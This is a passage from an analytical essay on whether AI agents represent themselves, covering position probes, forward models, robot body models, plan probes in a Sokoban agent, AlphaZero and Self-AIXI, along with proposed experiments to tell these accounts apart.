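In most grid experiments with language models, the model doesn't have to work out which symbol represents it. The prompt in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the sentence "You are represented by the symbol 'A' in the grid." The model could still lose track of where the A was. An upward move ended one run with a 51-point penalty, which the paper attributes to the model's difficulty converting a letter's place in the text into a column number. Unlike the agent in the two-figure game, which could have accurate positions without a self-tag, this model had the tag but did not track its position reliably.

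Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the activations of a model playing this kind of game. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach the goal. They then trained a probe to use the model's activations and a square's coordinates to classify that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (filler that brought smaller mazes up to full size). Running the probe on every square produced a map of the maze decoded from the model's activations.

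A two-layer probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the probe finds the agent's own square, because each maze has only one. The two-layer probe labelled that square "agent" in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The square it rated most likely to be the agent's was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

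These results show that the model encodes roughly where the A is, but they can't show that it represents the A as its own figure. The prompt's legend defines the letter as the "current agent position", and the probe's label came from the same letter. "Agent" is one of five kinds of square, like "goal", and a model describing the maze for somebody else might produce the same map. Arghal and colleagues were investigating whether the model pursues a goal and make no claim about a self-model.

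A small change would make the experiment informative about ownership. The maze could contain an A and a B, with a legend that assigned the model A in half the runs and B in the rest. An investigator could then train a probe to find the figure the model controls in mazes where that figure is A, and test the probe in mazes where it is B. A probe that had only learned to find the letter A would pick the wrong figure every time.

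### A program that searches its input for itself

The game-playing program in *Marti-5*, which uses no neural network, has to find its own body in its input. In the Atari games Pong and Breakout, that input is the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the byte that holds the position of the program's paddle is not labelled. The program selects the 10% of bytes that change most actively and treats each as a candidate for its own state.

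For every candidate, it measures how much its previous action helps to predict the next value:

PMI = log₂ [ P(w_n | a_{n−1}, w_{n−1}) / P(w_n | w_{n−1}) ]

Here w_n is the candidate's value at step n, a_{n−1} is the action before it, and PMI is pointwise mutual information, measured in bits. After several thousand predictions, the program keeps the candidates whose average PMI is at least 1 bit and deletes the rest. An average of 1 bit means that knowing the action typically doubles the probability of the value that occurs. In Pong, the program's own paddle should pass and the opponent's should fail.

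The four-figure game shows why this works. Suppose the player presses all four keys equally often. An observer who doesn't know which key was pressed can predict the next move of the player's own figure with probability 1/4, and an observer who does know can predict it with probability 1, so the key provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the move. A decoy's next move has probability 1/4 either way, so the key provides 0 bits. The measure also depends on the player pressing different keys. If the player only pressed "east", an observer could predict the figure's moves with certainty without knowing the key, and its score would also be 0.

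Once the search is over, one group of modules chooses the most desirable next situation, and another votes for the action most likely to move the coordinate the program has identified as its own to its place in that situation. After 50,000 games, the program lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 15.8 for the previous version, which had no search, and 20.4 for random play. In Breakout it scored 50, against 31 for an average human. According to the paper, the program beats average humans at both games, but the paper's own table has humans losing at Pong by only 3 points. The improvement over the previous version suggests that finding its own coordinate helps the program, although the two versions may differ in other respects.

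*Marti-5* anticipates the objection that all this is "mere agent localization", and replies that a self could be nothing else in such a simple world. The reply is partly fair. The program selects its paddle because of how the paddle responds to the program's actions. The ownership view requires this connection between body and action, which a position probe doesn't capture.

But the test detects control, and an agent can control things that aren't its body. A byte that recorded the last button pressed would pass. So would a crane the agent operated remotely, if it responded at once. The program's tag is also permanent. The program deletes failed candidates, and the published procedure has no step for reopening the search, so if the game gave it the other paddle, it would keep trying to steer the first.

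### Probing for a self-tag

A probe for a self-tag could apply Arghal and colleagues' design to the four identical figures. It would take the network's activations and one figure's coordinates, and predict whether that figure is the agent's. The investigator would reassign the figures at random in every round so that the probe could not rely on appearance or starting position.

The table above gives the probe's highest possible accuracy at each step. Before the first move, nothing in the network can contain the answer, and picking the likeliest figure should be right 25% of the time. The maximum rises to 68% after one move and 91% after two. A higher score would mean that the answer was coming from another source. The network also needs information about which action it took. Some agents sample actions from the policy's probabilities and don't receive the chosen action as input, so they have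 little to compare the figures' movements with.

Even if the score rose at the right rate, the probe might only have learned to find the figure that moves with a purpose, because a trained agent steers its figure towards the goal while the decoys wander. One remedy is to let a competent scripted player control one of the decoys. Another is to show the network a recording of somebody else's game, in which no figure responds to the network's outputs. A probe that detects purposeful movement would still pick out the figure heading for the goal, but the score of a probe that reads a self-tag should fall back towards 25%.

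The most informative test is to swap the controls in the middle of a round, so that the agent's actions stop moving the left-hand figure and start moving the right-hand one, with no visible sign of the change. The swap itself does not alter any positions, so a position probe's output would stay the same. A self-tag should stay on the left-hand figure until the agent moves again, then shift to the right-hand figure over the next few moves.

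An agent that has never experienced a swap may fail this test even though it has a self-tag. By the third or fourth move it will usually have ruled out every figure but one, and if that figure then goes the wrong way, it has no candidates left unless it has learned that control can switch between figures. The investigator should therefore include occasional swaps in training, and treat a tag that never moves as a rigid one, like the tag in *Marti-5*, before concluding that the agent has none. For an agent with a centred camera, the swap would also move the camera, and the agent could fail to notice that it had changed bodies.

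All these calculations assume that the agent knows what its keys do. If the keys might be connected to the four directions in any order, the agent learns nothing from the first press about which figure is its own, because any figure's move could be the right response. It can look for the figure that repeats its move only when it presses the same key again. The agent therefore has to work out two things at the same time: which body it controls and how that body responds to the keys.

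## The view that a self-model is a lasting model of the body and its actions

A figure may stand in column 11 for only one step of a game, and the left-hand figure may be the agent's own for only one round. Defenders of the body-model view look for something that lasts longer, a model of what the body can do and what the agent will sense when it moves. The central part of such a model is a forward model, which internally predicts how the agent's own actions will change its body or its inputs.

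### Telling one's own movements from the world's

A person can feel a tree branch move either when they shake it or when they rest a hand on it while the wind shakes it. The biologist Erich von Holst used this example to distinguish sensations that an animal causes from those that the world causes. The same receptors in the skin and joints respond in both cases, so the animal needs some other way to tell them apart.

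Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, set out the usual account of how it does so. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy. The forward model uses the copy and the current input to predict the next input. The brain then compares the prediction with what the senses deliver and attributes any difference to the world:

e = o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t)

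Here o_t is the input at step t, a_t is the command, f is the forward model, and e is the part of the next input that the agent did not cause. Suppose a robot turns its camera 5 degrees to the left. The forward model predicts that the picture will shift 5 degrees to the right. If the picture shifts 8 degrees, e is the extra 3 degrees, which something outside the robot caused, perhaps somebody bumping it.

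Von Holst and Mittelstaedt found signs of this process in flies. When a striped cylinder rotates around a fly, the fly turns its body as if to steady itself. When the fly turns voluntarily in a still cylinder, the stripes move across its eyes in a similar way, but it doesn't correct for the motion. They then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which in effect swapped its eyes. Each turn the fly began now moved the stripes across its eyes in the opposite direction from usual, and its corrections turned it further in the same direction until it spun.

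An agent that learns its forward model from experience has trouble separating the two kinds of change, because it only ever senses them together. Wilkins and Stathis describe a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground and then used it to stay upright on slopes. Gravity had acted on the robot throughout its training, so the model included gravity's effects among those of the robot's own commands. They argue that the robot would therefore fail to steady itself on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

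Their remedy is to let the agent sometimes do nothing. They train a network F to predict the total change in the input x after each action a, including a "null" action ∅, and take the self-caused part to be

F(x, a) − F(x, ∅)

Suppose the robot's camera stands on a platform that turns 2 degrees at every step, and the robot turns the camera another 5 degrees in the same direction. An ordinary forward model learns to predict 7 degrees and attributes all 7 to the robot. The network F predicts 7 degrees if the robot turns the camera and 2 if it does nothing, and subtracting the second from the first gives the 5 degrees the robot caused. The subtraction works only if the rest of the world would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did.

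In a simulated pole-balancing task, this method correctly attributed gravity's effects to the world. In the Atari game Freeway, it separated the player's chicken from the passing cars. Wilkins and Stathis add that the agent still doesn't recognise its body as an independent entity, because they gave it no means of doing so. A forward model can therefore separate what the agent causes in its input from what the world causes, without containing any symbol for the agent.

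### When a model of actions is a model of a body

According to the philosopher Susan Hurley, an agent has a perspective if what it perceives and what it does depend systematically on each other, and if it keeps track of that dependence. For example, someone walking round a table sees its shape change continuously but does not take the table to be moving.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a criterion for AI systems. They list 14 properties that are important according to theories of consciousness, including embodiment. A system is embodied in their sense if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. A simulated body is enough. They offer embodiment as one of many signs of consciousness, not as a definition of a self-model, but their criterion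 is a fairly precise statement of what the body-model view requires.

This view excludes some agents with excellent models of their own actions. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best human player of the board game Go, evaluated what would follow from its possible moves. Butlin and colleagues count it as an agent without a body. Embodied systems occupy a position that limits what they can see and do, and they usually have limbs or other parts that need continuous steering, but AlphaGo has no such position or parts. Its next input may also depend on its opponent's reply, whereas turning one's head changes the view directly and in a regular way. Finally, AlphaGo used its model for planning, while Butlin and colleagues associate bodies with other uses, such as telling self-caused changes from outside ones or correcting a movement already under way.

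Butlin and colleagues then assessed three systems that do control bodies. One, PaLM-E, is a language model that also takes in images. It plans a robot's task in words, and a separately trained network turns the words into movements. They doubt that the combination is embodied, even though it controls a physical robot. PaLM-E learned to predict text and the movement network learned to copy human operators, so neither was trained on the effects of its own outputs. The movement network receives some past observations, which could show that a block is sliding north when the instruction was to push it east. But the network could learn to correct the error without learning what its own commands do.

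The "virtual rodent" is a simulated rat body that can move in 38 independent ways. A recurrent network learned to control it in four tasks through reinforcement learning. The network is a promising candidate for having a self-model because it could have learned how its commands change its sensory input. However, nothing in the rodent's surroundings moved by itself, and the network could apparently have solved the tasks by combining stock movements such as running, jumping and rearing. Butlin and colleagues leave open whether the tasks were demanding enough to produce a self-model.

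They consider AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a very wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, the most likely of the three to be embodied. It controls a much simpler body than the rodent does, but its training included an explicit goal of making predictions from past inputs and outputs. This may be weaker support than it seems, because by their description the network learned to predict future actions, values and rewards. Only the rewards come from outside the agent, so a network could do well on this goal without predicting what it would see after a step to the left.

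Butlin and colleagues based these verdicts on descriptions of each system's design, training and behaviour. They point out that such descriptions may not reveal whether a network relies on a model of the effects of its outputs, and that finding out may require examining the information in its hidden layers.

A later journal version by Butlin, Long and others, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), still uses such properties to adjust confidence that a system is conscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?*, a reply that contrasts their approach with a biological view of consciousness, questions whether anyone can judge that a specific AI is conscious. Researchers can study body models without settling that dispute, since a machine might model its body without being conscious.

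Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard for a self-model in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They accept that some reinforcement learning agents have "rudimentary self-models" because they learn how motor commands translate into sensory changes. But their indicator requires a system to represent itself as a unified entity that owns its parts and persists through time, and they judge that these agents don't meet it. A forward model, which predicts the sensory effects of motor commands, can stay in use for years without representing anything as persisting through time.

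### Machines that model their own bodies

Engineers have also built body models on purpose. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred a model of its own structure by moving and sensing the results, then used the model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

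The robot used its model to plan, much as AlphaGo did, but it would be odd to deny that this was a model of a body. Butlin and colleagues argue that planning does not show that a system is embodied. It does not count against embodiment either. The change to the leg is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because the robot's model changed when its body did, while the ground stayed the same.

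In that robot, the model was a separate component. Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, encourage an ordinary learning agent to separate its body from the scene within its own features. Their network converts a few frames of video into a list of numbers and divides the list into a long part for the scene, h_s, and a short part for the agent, h_a. A recurrent predictor updates only the agent part, using the actions that the robot is going to take. To reconstruct the frame at a later time k, the network combines the updated agent part with the scene part from the earlier time c:

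x̂_k = D(h_s at time c, predicted h_a at time k)

Here D is the part of the network that generates the image. Training reduces the squared difference between x̂_k and the real frame. Because the agent part is short, the error is lowest when the predictor focuses on what the actions make most predictable, which is mostly the robot's own arm.

When the simulated robot picked up a hammer, the network predicted the hammer's movement along with the arm's. When the robot pulled a door open, the door stayed mostly still in the predicted frames. Serra Nunes and colleagues explain that the robot's actions completely determine how a held hammer moves, whereas the way the door and arm moved together varied between episodes. They see the hammer's inclusion as a strength of the method, since people also adapt their sense of their own bodies when they pick up tools. If this explanation is right, the boundary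 of the body depends on the training data, and a door that always opened in the same way might have counted as part of the robot.

The researchers added their method to DrQ-v2, an existing algorithm for learning from images, and tested it on 26 simulated tasks. The method improved learning in 21 tasks and worsened it in none. Its advantage over other methods was larger in tasks that required tools. The forward model improves the visual features the network learns, but the policy acts on the features of the current frames and does not receive the predicted ones. Whether that counts as using the model "in perception or control" is debatable.

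### A robot that predicts its own motion and corrects itself

*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) looked for a forward model in a robot that nobody had designed to have one. The robot drives through a building to a given point. Three times a second, its network chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. The network receives camera images, distance readings, its previous command and two estimates of the robot's position and velocity. One of those estimates, called odometry, comes from wheel sensors.

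After training in a simulator that imitated the robot's real delays and inertia, the network reached the goal in 92.5% of trials with the physical robot. After training in a simulator where the robot reached every commanded speed instantly, it succeeded in 10%. The network's success therefore depended on training that matched how this body moves.

Janny and colleagues suspected that the network had learned something like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. In a simple version with one position, the filter alternates between a prediction and a correction:

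predict: p⁻ = f(p, a)
correct: p = p⁻ + K(z − p⁻)

Here p is the estimated position, a is the command, f is a forward model, and z is a measurement of the position. K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable. Suppose the forward model predicts that the robot has moved 30 centimetres, the wheel measurement is 40, and K is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 centimetres. The fly seems to attribute a mismatch to the world, but the filter also allows for errors in the forward model's prediction.

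If the network works like this, both faulty sensors and an altered body should impair its performance. The researchers added noise to the odometry and, separately, made the simulated robot respond more slowly, overshoot its target speeds or move at a different top speed. To compare these disturbances, they ran 1,000 five-second sequences of commands with and without each change and measured the average distance between the resulting paths. When these distances were similar, noisy odometry reduced success the most, but slower responses and overshooting reduced it almost as much.

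This result fits the predict-and-correct account but doesn't rule out a simpler one. The network might have learned reactions suited to a certain delay, which would go wrong in a slower robot even if the network never predicted anything.

A linear probe provides more direct evidence. It predicted the robot's position about six seconds later from the network's memory at a single moment, with an average error of 0.77 metres. The robot could have travelled 6 metres in that time at its top speed in training. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the last command before the predicted moment, though that command is information about the future.

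Predicting where a robot will be in six seconds requires some idea of what it will do, so Janny and colleagues take the probe's success as evidence of a short-range plan as well as a model of how the robot moves. But the memory also has access to the robot's current velocity, so a probe could do fairly well by assuming that the robot will keep moving at that velocity. Comparing the probe's errors with those of a constant-velocity guess would show how much the network's forward model contributes.

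The study included 262 episodes with the physical robot, but the disturbance tests and the position probe used simulated runs. The physical episodes provide more evidence about how the trained network performs and what its memory is for. For example, clearing the memory every three seconds lowered the success rate from 100% to 75% in one test.

If the network has a body model, it is rigid. Janny and colleagues trained another version that received the altered robot's characteristics, such as its response time, as an extra input. It succeeded more often than the original in every altered condition, by up to 31 percentage points. The original network evidently could not work out enough about the change from its own experience, as Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot could when part of its leg was missing.

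### A self defined by what stays constant

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, identify a self by its permanence. They imagine two people learning to swim, one with decades of varied physical experience and the other with experience of a single task. The first should learn faster, because that person has already separated what is specific to each activity from what all activities share. According to the researchers, the only thing the activities all share is the agent itself. They therefore define a minimal self as the part of a controller that stays stable while its tasks change, and do not claim that this amounts to consciousness.

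Their main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. A single network learned to walk, spin in place and hop, in that order, for 50 cycles. Only the reward changed between behaviours. The team did this 10 times from different random starting points and compared the results with eight runs in which the robot kept training on one behaviour.

The network had two hidden layers of 150 neurons each. (A neuron here is a unit that computes one activation.) To find groups of neurons that work together, the researchers fed every trained network the same set of robot states and recorded the activations. For each pair of neurons they computed

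R_ij = (a_i · a_j) / (|a_i| |a_j|)

where a_i lists neuron i's activations across all those states, after rescaling. They linked two neurons if R_ij was at least 0.7 in size, whether positive or negative, and treated each connected cluster as a group. They called the largest group in a layer the "self" and pooled all the other neurons as the "task" part.

The researchers then measured how much each part changed when the robot learned a new behaviour. Neuron 12 may have one function in the walking network and another in the spinning network, so they paired the neurons of the two networks one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity. Each pair's persistence score is the average of two similarities, one between the two neurons' activations and the other between how each neuron relates to the rest of its network. A score of 0.9 means that the pair has changed by 10%.

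In the 10 continual-learning runs, the task part changed more than the self part at each switch, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The self part grew to about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In runs that trained only on walking, the largest group stayed very small. It persisted nearly as much as the other neurons in the first layer and only modestly more in the second. The team also found that the largest group was more stable in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned sequences of manipulation tasks.

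Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for the gap. That calculation treats 916 switches as separate observations, although they come from only 10 runs. The researchers describe the value as a measure of consistency, not a literal count of independent trials. The gap is still large and regular enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

They also tested whether the self part matters for learning. In the freezing test, they held some neurons' incoming weights constant while the robot learned its next behaviour. In the lesioning test, they reset a fixed number of neurons, erasing what those neurons had learned. They compared each intervention on the self part with an equally large one on the task part.

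| Test | Matched pairs of runs | Which choice worked better | Median advantage | Resamples with the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | Freezing self neurons | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Lesioning | 504 | Lesioning task neurons | 0.6% | 91.3% |

These effects are small, although a second, rank-based analysis gave more than 99% confidence in their direction. The freezing result is also close to what the persistence scores alone would predict, because freezing neurons that would have changed little anyway has little effect. Lesioning is the more informative test, but a median difference of 0.6% is weak evidence for calling a group of neurons the robot's self.

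### What else stayed constant

The analysis labels the largest group in any layer the "self", including in the control runs, so it always finds one. The result is that this group was also the most persistent when tasks varied.

Part of that result might come from the scoring. A neuron in a group of 80 resembles many others, so it may have dozens of acceptable matches in the next network, while a neuron that resembles no other might have one or none. The largest groups in the control runs were much smaller, so this would have raised their scores less. Comparing groups of equal size, or matching the neurons on one set of states and scoring them on another, would show how much the scoring contributes.

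The more basic difficulty is that the robot's tasks shared more than its body. The four-legged robot always moved on the same flat floor, with the same gravity and friction. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues kept these standard settings so that nobody could attribute the stable group to a finely tuned environment. But keeping them fixed also made it impossible to tell a model of the body from a model of the floor. Wilkins and Stathis found the same problem in the two-legged robot, whose forward model had come to include gravity. All three rewards also penalised jerky or rapidly changing movements. A stable group might therefore represent legs, floors, smooth movement or some mixture of these.

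The researchers also did not decode any fact about the body from the group. They could have tested whether joint angles or contact with the ground were easier to decode from the self part than from the task part. Even a positive result would be incomplete evidence for the body-model view, which is mainly about lasting properties such as the length of a leg. The leg's length never varied in this experiment, so a probe for it would have had only one label to learn.

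Constancy is also a doubtful criterion for a self-model, because the body can change. A good body model should stay the same across tasks but update when the body changes, for example when the agent loses a leg.

### Changing the body and keeping the floor

An experiment could separate these readings by changing either the robot's body or its environment. After the robot had gone through many cycles of walking, spinning and hopping, an investigator would lengthen one of its legs, keep the floor and gravity the same, and let the network adapt. In a parallel run, the investigator would leave the body unchanged and reduce gravity or tilt the floor.

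| Change | If the group models the body | If the group models the floor and gravity | If the group holds general habits of smooth control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | Stays mostly the same | Stays mostly the same | Stays mostly the same |
| Longer leg only | Changes | Stays mostly the same | Stays mostly the same |
| Weaker gravity or a tilted floor only | Stays mostly the same | Changes | Stays mostly the same |

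The published experiment covers only the first row, where all three readings predict the same outcome. Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because a larger disturbance will cause more relearning regardless of where the network stores the relevant information. The investigator could use Janny and colleagues' method to choose changes of equal size, checking that the same commands carry the robot equally far from its usual path after each change.

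Some properties of the body and the world are also hard to separate in principle. A heavier robot and stronger gravity both increase the load on the legs, and a network that has encountered only one of them may respond to both in the same way. Changing leg length is a better test than changing weight, because a longer leg reaches further even when it is off the ground. Testing several different changes to the body and several to the world would be safer still.

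Investigators could then probe for the body variable itself. They would train one recurrent network to control robots whose leg length varies from episode to episode, without including the length in the input. The network would have to infer it from how the robot responds to the first few commands. If a probe could read leg length better from the largest group than from an equal number of other neurons, but could read gravity better from the other neurons, that would be good reason to call the group a body model. To meet Butlin and colleagues' criterion, the group would still have to affect how the robot moves. It might also contain nothing about which commands the robot would choose, because a forward model predicts the result of a command regardless of where the command came from.

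## The view that a self-model must represent how the agent itself acts

Supporters of the policy view hold that a system has a self-model only if it represents its own habits of action well enough to predict what it would do in situations it isn't in, including ones where it would fail. A forward model doesn't meet this condition, because it can predict that a step east will bring a new column of squares into view, but not whether the agent will take that step.

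Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They estimate how strongly the evidence favours consciousness in different systems, and "self-modeling" is one of the 20 broad features they consider. A system has this feature if it maintains a model of its own capabilities, states and characteristics, and can use the model to predict its behaviour, understand its limitations and tell itself from others. A decodable grid position does not give a system any of these abilities.

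### A policy, a plan and a policy model

The agent in the key-and-door game can have a habit of fetching the nearer key, as part of its policy π(a|s), without representing that habit.

A plan represents actions for the situation the agent is in. If a key lies two squares to the west, some of the agent's activations may encode "west, west, pick up the key, go to the door". A policy model, π̂(a|s′), estimates what the agent would do in a state s′, and the agent can use it while in another state. For example, an agent in a room with one key could use a policy model to predict which of two keys it would fetch in a different room.

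An agent's policy model can describe how another agent acts. For example, a chess coach can have an accurate model of a pupil's habits without sharing any of them.

To represent its own limits, an agent needs a world model as well as a policy model. A policy model alone would predict that the agent searches only the three walls where doors appeared in training, but not that this search will fail when the door is in the north wall.

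Many agents have a rough substitute: a value estimate, learned alongside the policy, that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from the current state. A low value can reflect the agent's own weaknesses, but a single number doesn't separate them from the difficulty of the task. For this agent, the correct value is zero both in a room with no door and in a room with a north door, though only the second zero is due to a limit of the agent. The estimate may also be wrong for north doors, since the agent never encountered one in training.

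### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The hardest case to classify comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels, each with four boxes on an 8-by-8 board. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure.

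Its network has three recurrent layers laid out like the board, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. At each step of the game, the network runs through all three layers three times before it acts. Bush and colleagues call each pass a tick.

They probed for two facts about each square. "Agent approach direction" is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or "never", meaning the event won't happen again in that level. An investigator can assign these labels only after watching the agent finish, because they depend on what this particular agent goes on to do.

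The smallest probes used one square's 32 numbers and had 160 weights. Larger ones used a 3-by-3 patch. Because most squares have the label "never", the researchers calculated an F1 score for each label instead of relying on accuracy. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a label and is usually right when it predicts that label. The table gives the average F1 over the five labels for probes of the network's second layer and for baseline probes that received the raw board instead of the memory.

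| Fact about the square | Squares the probe receives | Probe on the memory | Probe on the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The baselines are rather weak because each probe receives only one square of the raw board, which doesn't show where the nearest target is, whereas the agent's memory at that square can include information from the whole board. Part of the gap may therefore come from information about the level rather than a route the agent has chosen.

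Another result is harder to explain that way. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions improved over the extra 15 ticks, although the board had not changed. In some levels, the decoded plan at first sent two boxes to the same target and then rerouted one of them.

The researchers also edited the plan. The probe's weights for a label k form a list of 32 numbers, w_k. Adding this list to the memory g at a square pushes the network towards encoding that label there:

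g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent would normally take the short one. They added the list for "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each figure below covers 200 levels and is averaged over five probes. The control used random lists of similar size.

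| Layer edited | Agent's own route (random control) | Box's route (random control) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any large disturbance along the short route can send the agent the other way. The probe's lists still did much better in every layer, so the plan affects what the agent does.

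### A description of the agent or a step in its choice

There is a good case for counting this plan as a self-model. A different agent might solve the same level by another route, which would give the squares different labels. The network therefore encodes information about its own future behaviour, sometimes dozens of moves ahead.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) make the case look even stronger in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They partly reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found the plan in 59 of its 96 memory channels, each of which holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The channel therefore represents how the agent itself will respond under a given condition, which is what a policy model should contain.

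But the same work shows that the network computes its next action from these path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels closest to the output, the agent took the action the researchers had chosen 99.7% of the time. Repeatedly erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. So the conditional statements may simply be the agent's policy.

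The editing experiments can't settle whether the Sokoban agent's representation is a plan or a self-model. Altering a description of an agent normally makes the description false, but the Sokoban agent did what its altered representation described. This suggests that the representation is a plan. However, a self-model that guides choices could have the same effect, just as people who become convinced that they always give up on hard puzzles may start giving up.

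At the first tick, the plan often contains a route that the agent will soon discard. A good model of the agent could predict this from the start, but the plan reflects the choice only once the network has made it. The plan also contains nothing about what the agent would do on squares it will never visit, which make up most of the board.

The plan may not be mainly about the agent. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. They suspect that it plans for the boxes first and adds its own movements where needed. They also tried to decode the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but probes with 10,240 weights did only slightly better than the baseline, so the network apparently doesn't store a list of its coming moves. In the similar network, edits based on a probe for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended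 82.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe for the agent's own movements.

Because the probes decode the agent's current decision about one puzzle, the Sokoban result is strong evidence of planning and weak evidence of a policy model.

### Programs that predict their own search

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, comes closer to having a policy model. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that receives a board position s and produces two outputs:

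(p, v) = f_θ(s)

θ is the network's weights, p is the probability of each move, and v is the expected result of the game. The program then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, lead to good positions and have had few simulations so far. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose its move.

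Training adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

where z is the game's actual result and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Suppose the simulations split 70%, 20% and 10% among three moves, and the network had predicted 50%, 30% and 20%. The middle term is then 0.887, and a perfect prediction would have reduced it to 0.802.

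The network thus learns to estimate what the whole program, including its search, would do. During a search, the program applies this estimate to thousands of positions that haven't occurred in the game, most of which never will.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns its own model of the game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero predicts its policy at every imagined future step. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) distinguishes the network's "policy prior" from the "behavior policy" that runs the search and chooses the actual move. This is very nearly the distinction between a model of a policy and the policy itself.

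Yet nothing in AlphaZero marks these predictions as being about itself. In training, the same network and search choose the moves for both sides. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) explains that the network's outputs take the perspective of whichever player is about to move. The program needs information about whose turn it is, but not about which player it is.

When AlphaZero played the chess program Stockfish, its search predicted Stockfish's replies with the same network it used for its own moves. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, so treating the opponent as a copy of itself can't have hurt its play much. But if AlphaZero had a characteristic weakness, its search would have predicted the same weakness in Stockfish.

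Supporters of the policy view could say that AlphaZero has a policy model without a self-tag, and that a self-model needs both. Shiller and colleagues' definition gives some support to this claim, since it includes telling oneself from others. In a game with only one player, every predicted move belongs to the same agent, so the tag may be unnecessary, just as Perry's Z-landers need no name for Z-land.

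### An agent with hypotheses about its own policy

Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, has an explicit policy model that is separate from the rest of the agent. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and searches all possible sequences of future actions, so no real computer could run it. In Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), predictions of the agent's own behaviour replace most of this search.

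Self-AIXI keeps a list of policies that it might be following and gives each a weight ω. After every action a, it updates the weights according to how well each policy π predicted that action from the history h:

new ω(π) = ω(π) × π(a|h) / ζ(a|h)

Here ζ(a|h) is the average prediction of all the policies, weighted by ω. The agent also keeps a list of possible environments ν with weights w. It scores an action by

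Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π|h) Σ_ν w(ν|h) Q^π_ν(h, a)

and takes the action with the highest score. Each term Q^π_ν is the reward to expect from taking action a now and then following policy π in environment ν. In plain terms, the agent asks how well an action would turn out given how it will probably behave afterwards.

A small example shows how beliefs about itself can change what it does. An agent gives equal weight to two policies. The "fetcher" steps towards a visible key with probability 0.9, and the "wanderer" does so with probability 0.25. After the agent has observed itself taking two such steps, the fetcher's weight is

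0.9² / (0.9² + 0.25²) ≈ 93%

The agent can now stay where it is, for a reward of 6, or enter a side room that contains a key. Entering is worth 9 if the agent then behaves like the fetcher and 2 if it behaves like the wanderer. At equal weights, entering has an expected value of 5.5, so the agent stays. With the updated weights, the expected value is about 8.5, so the agent goes in. The decision changes only because the agent has revised its estimate of its own habits.

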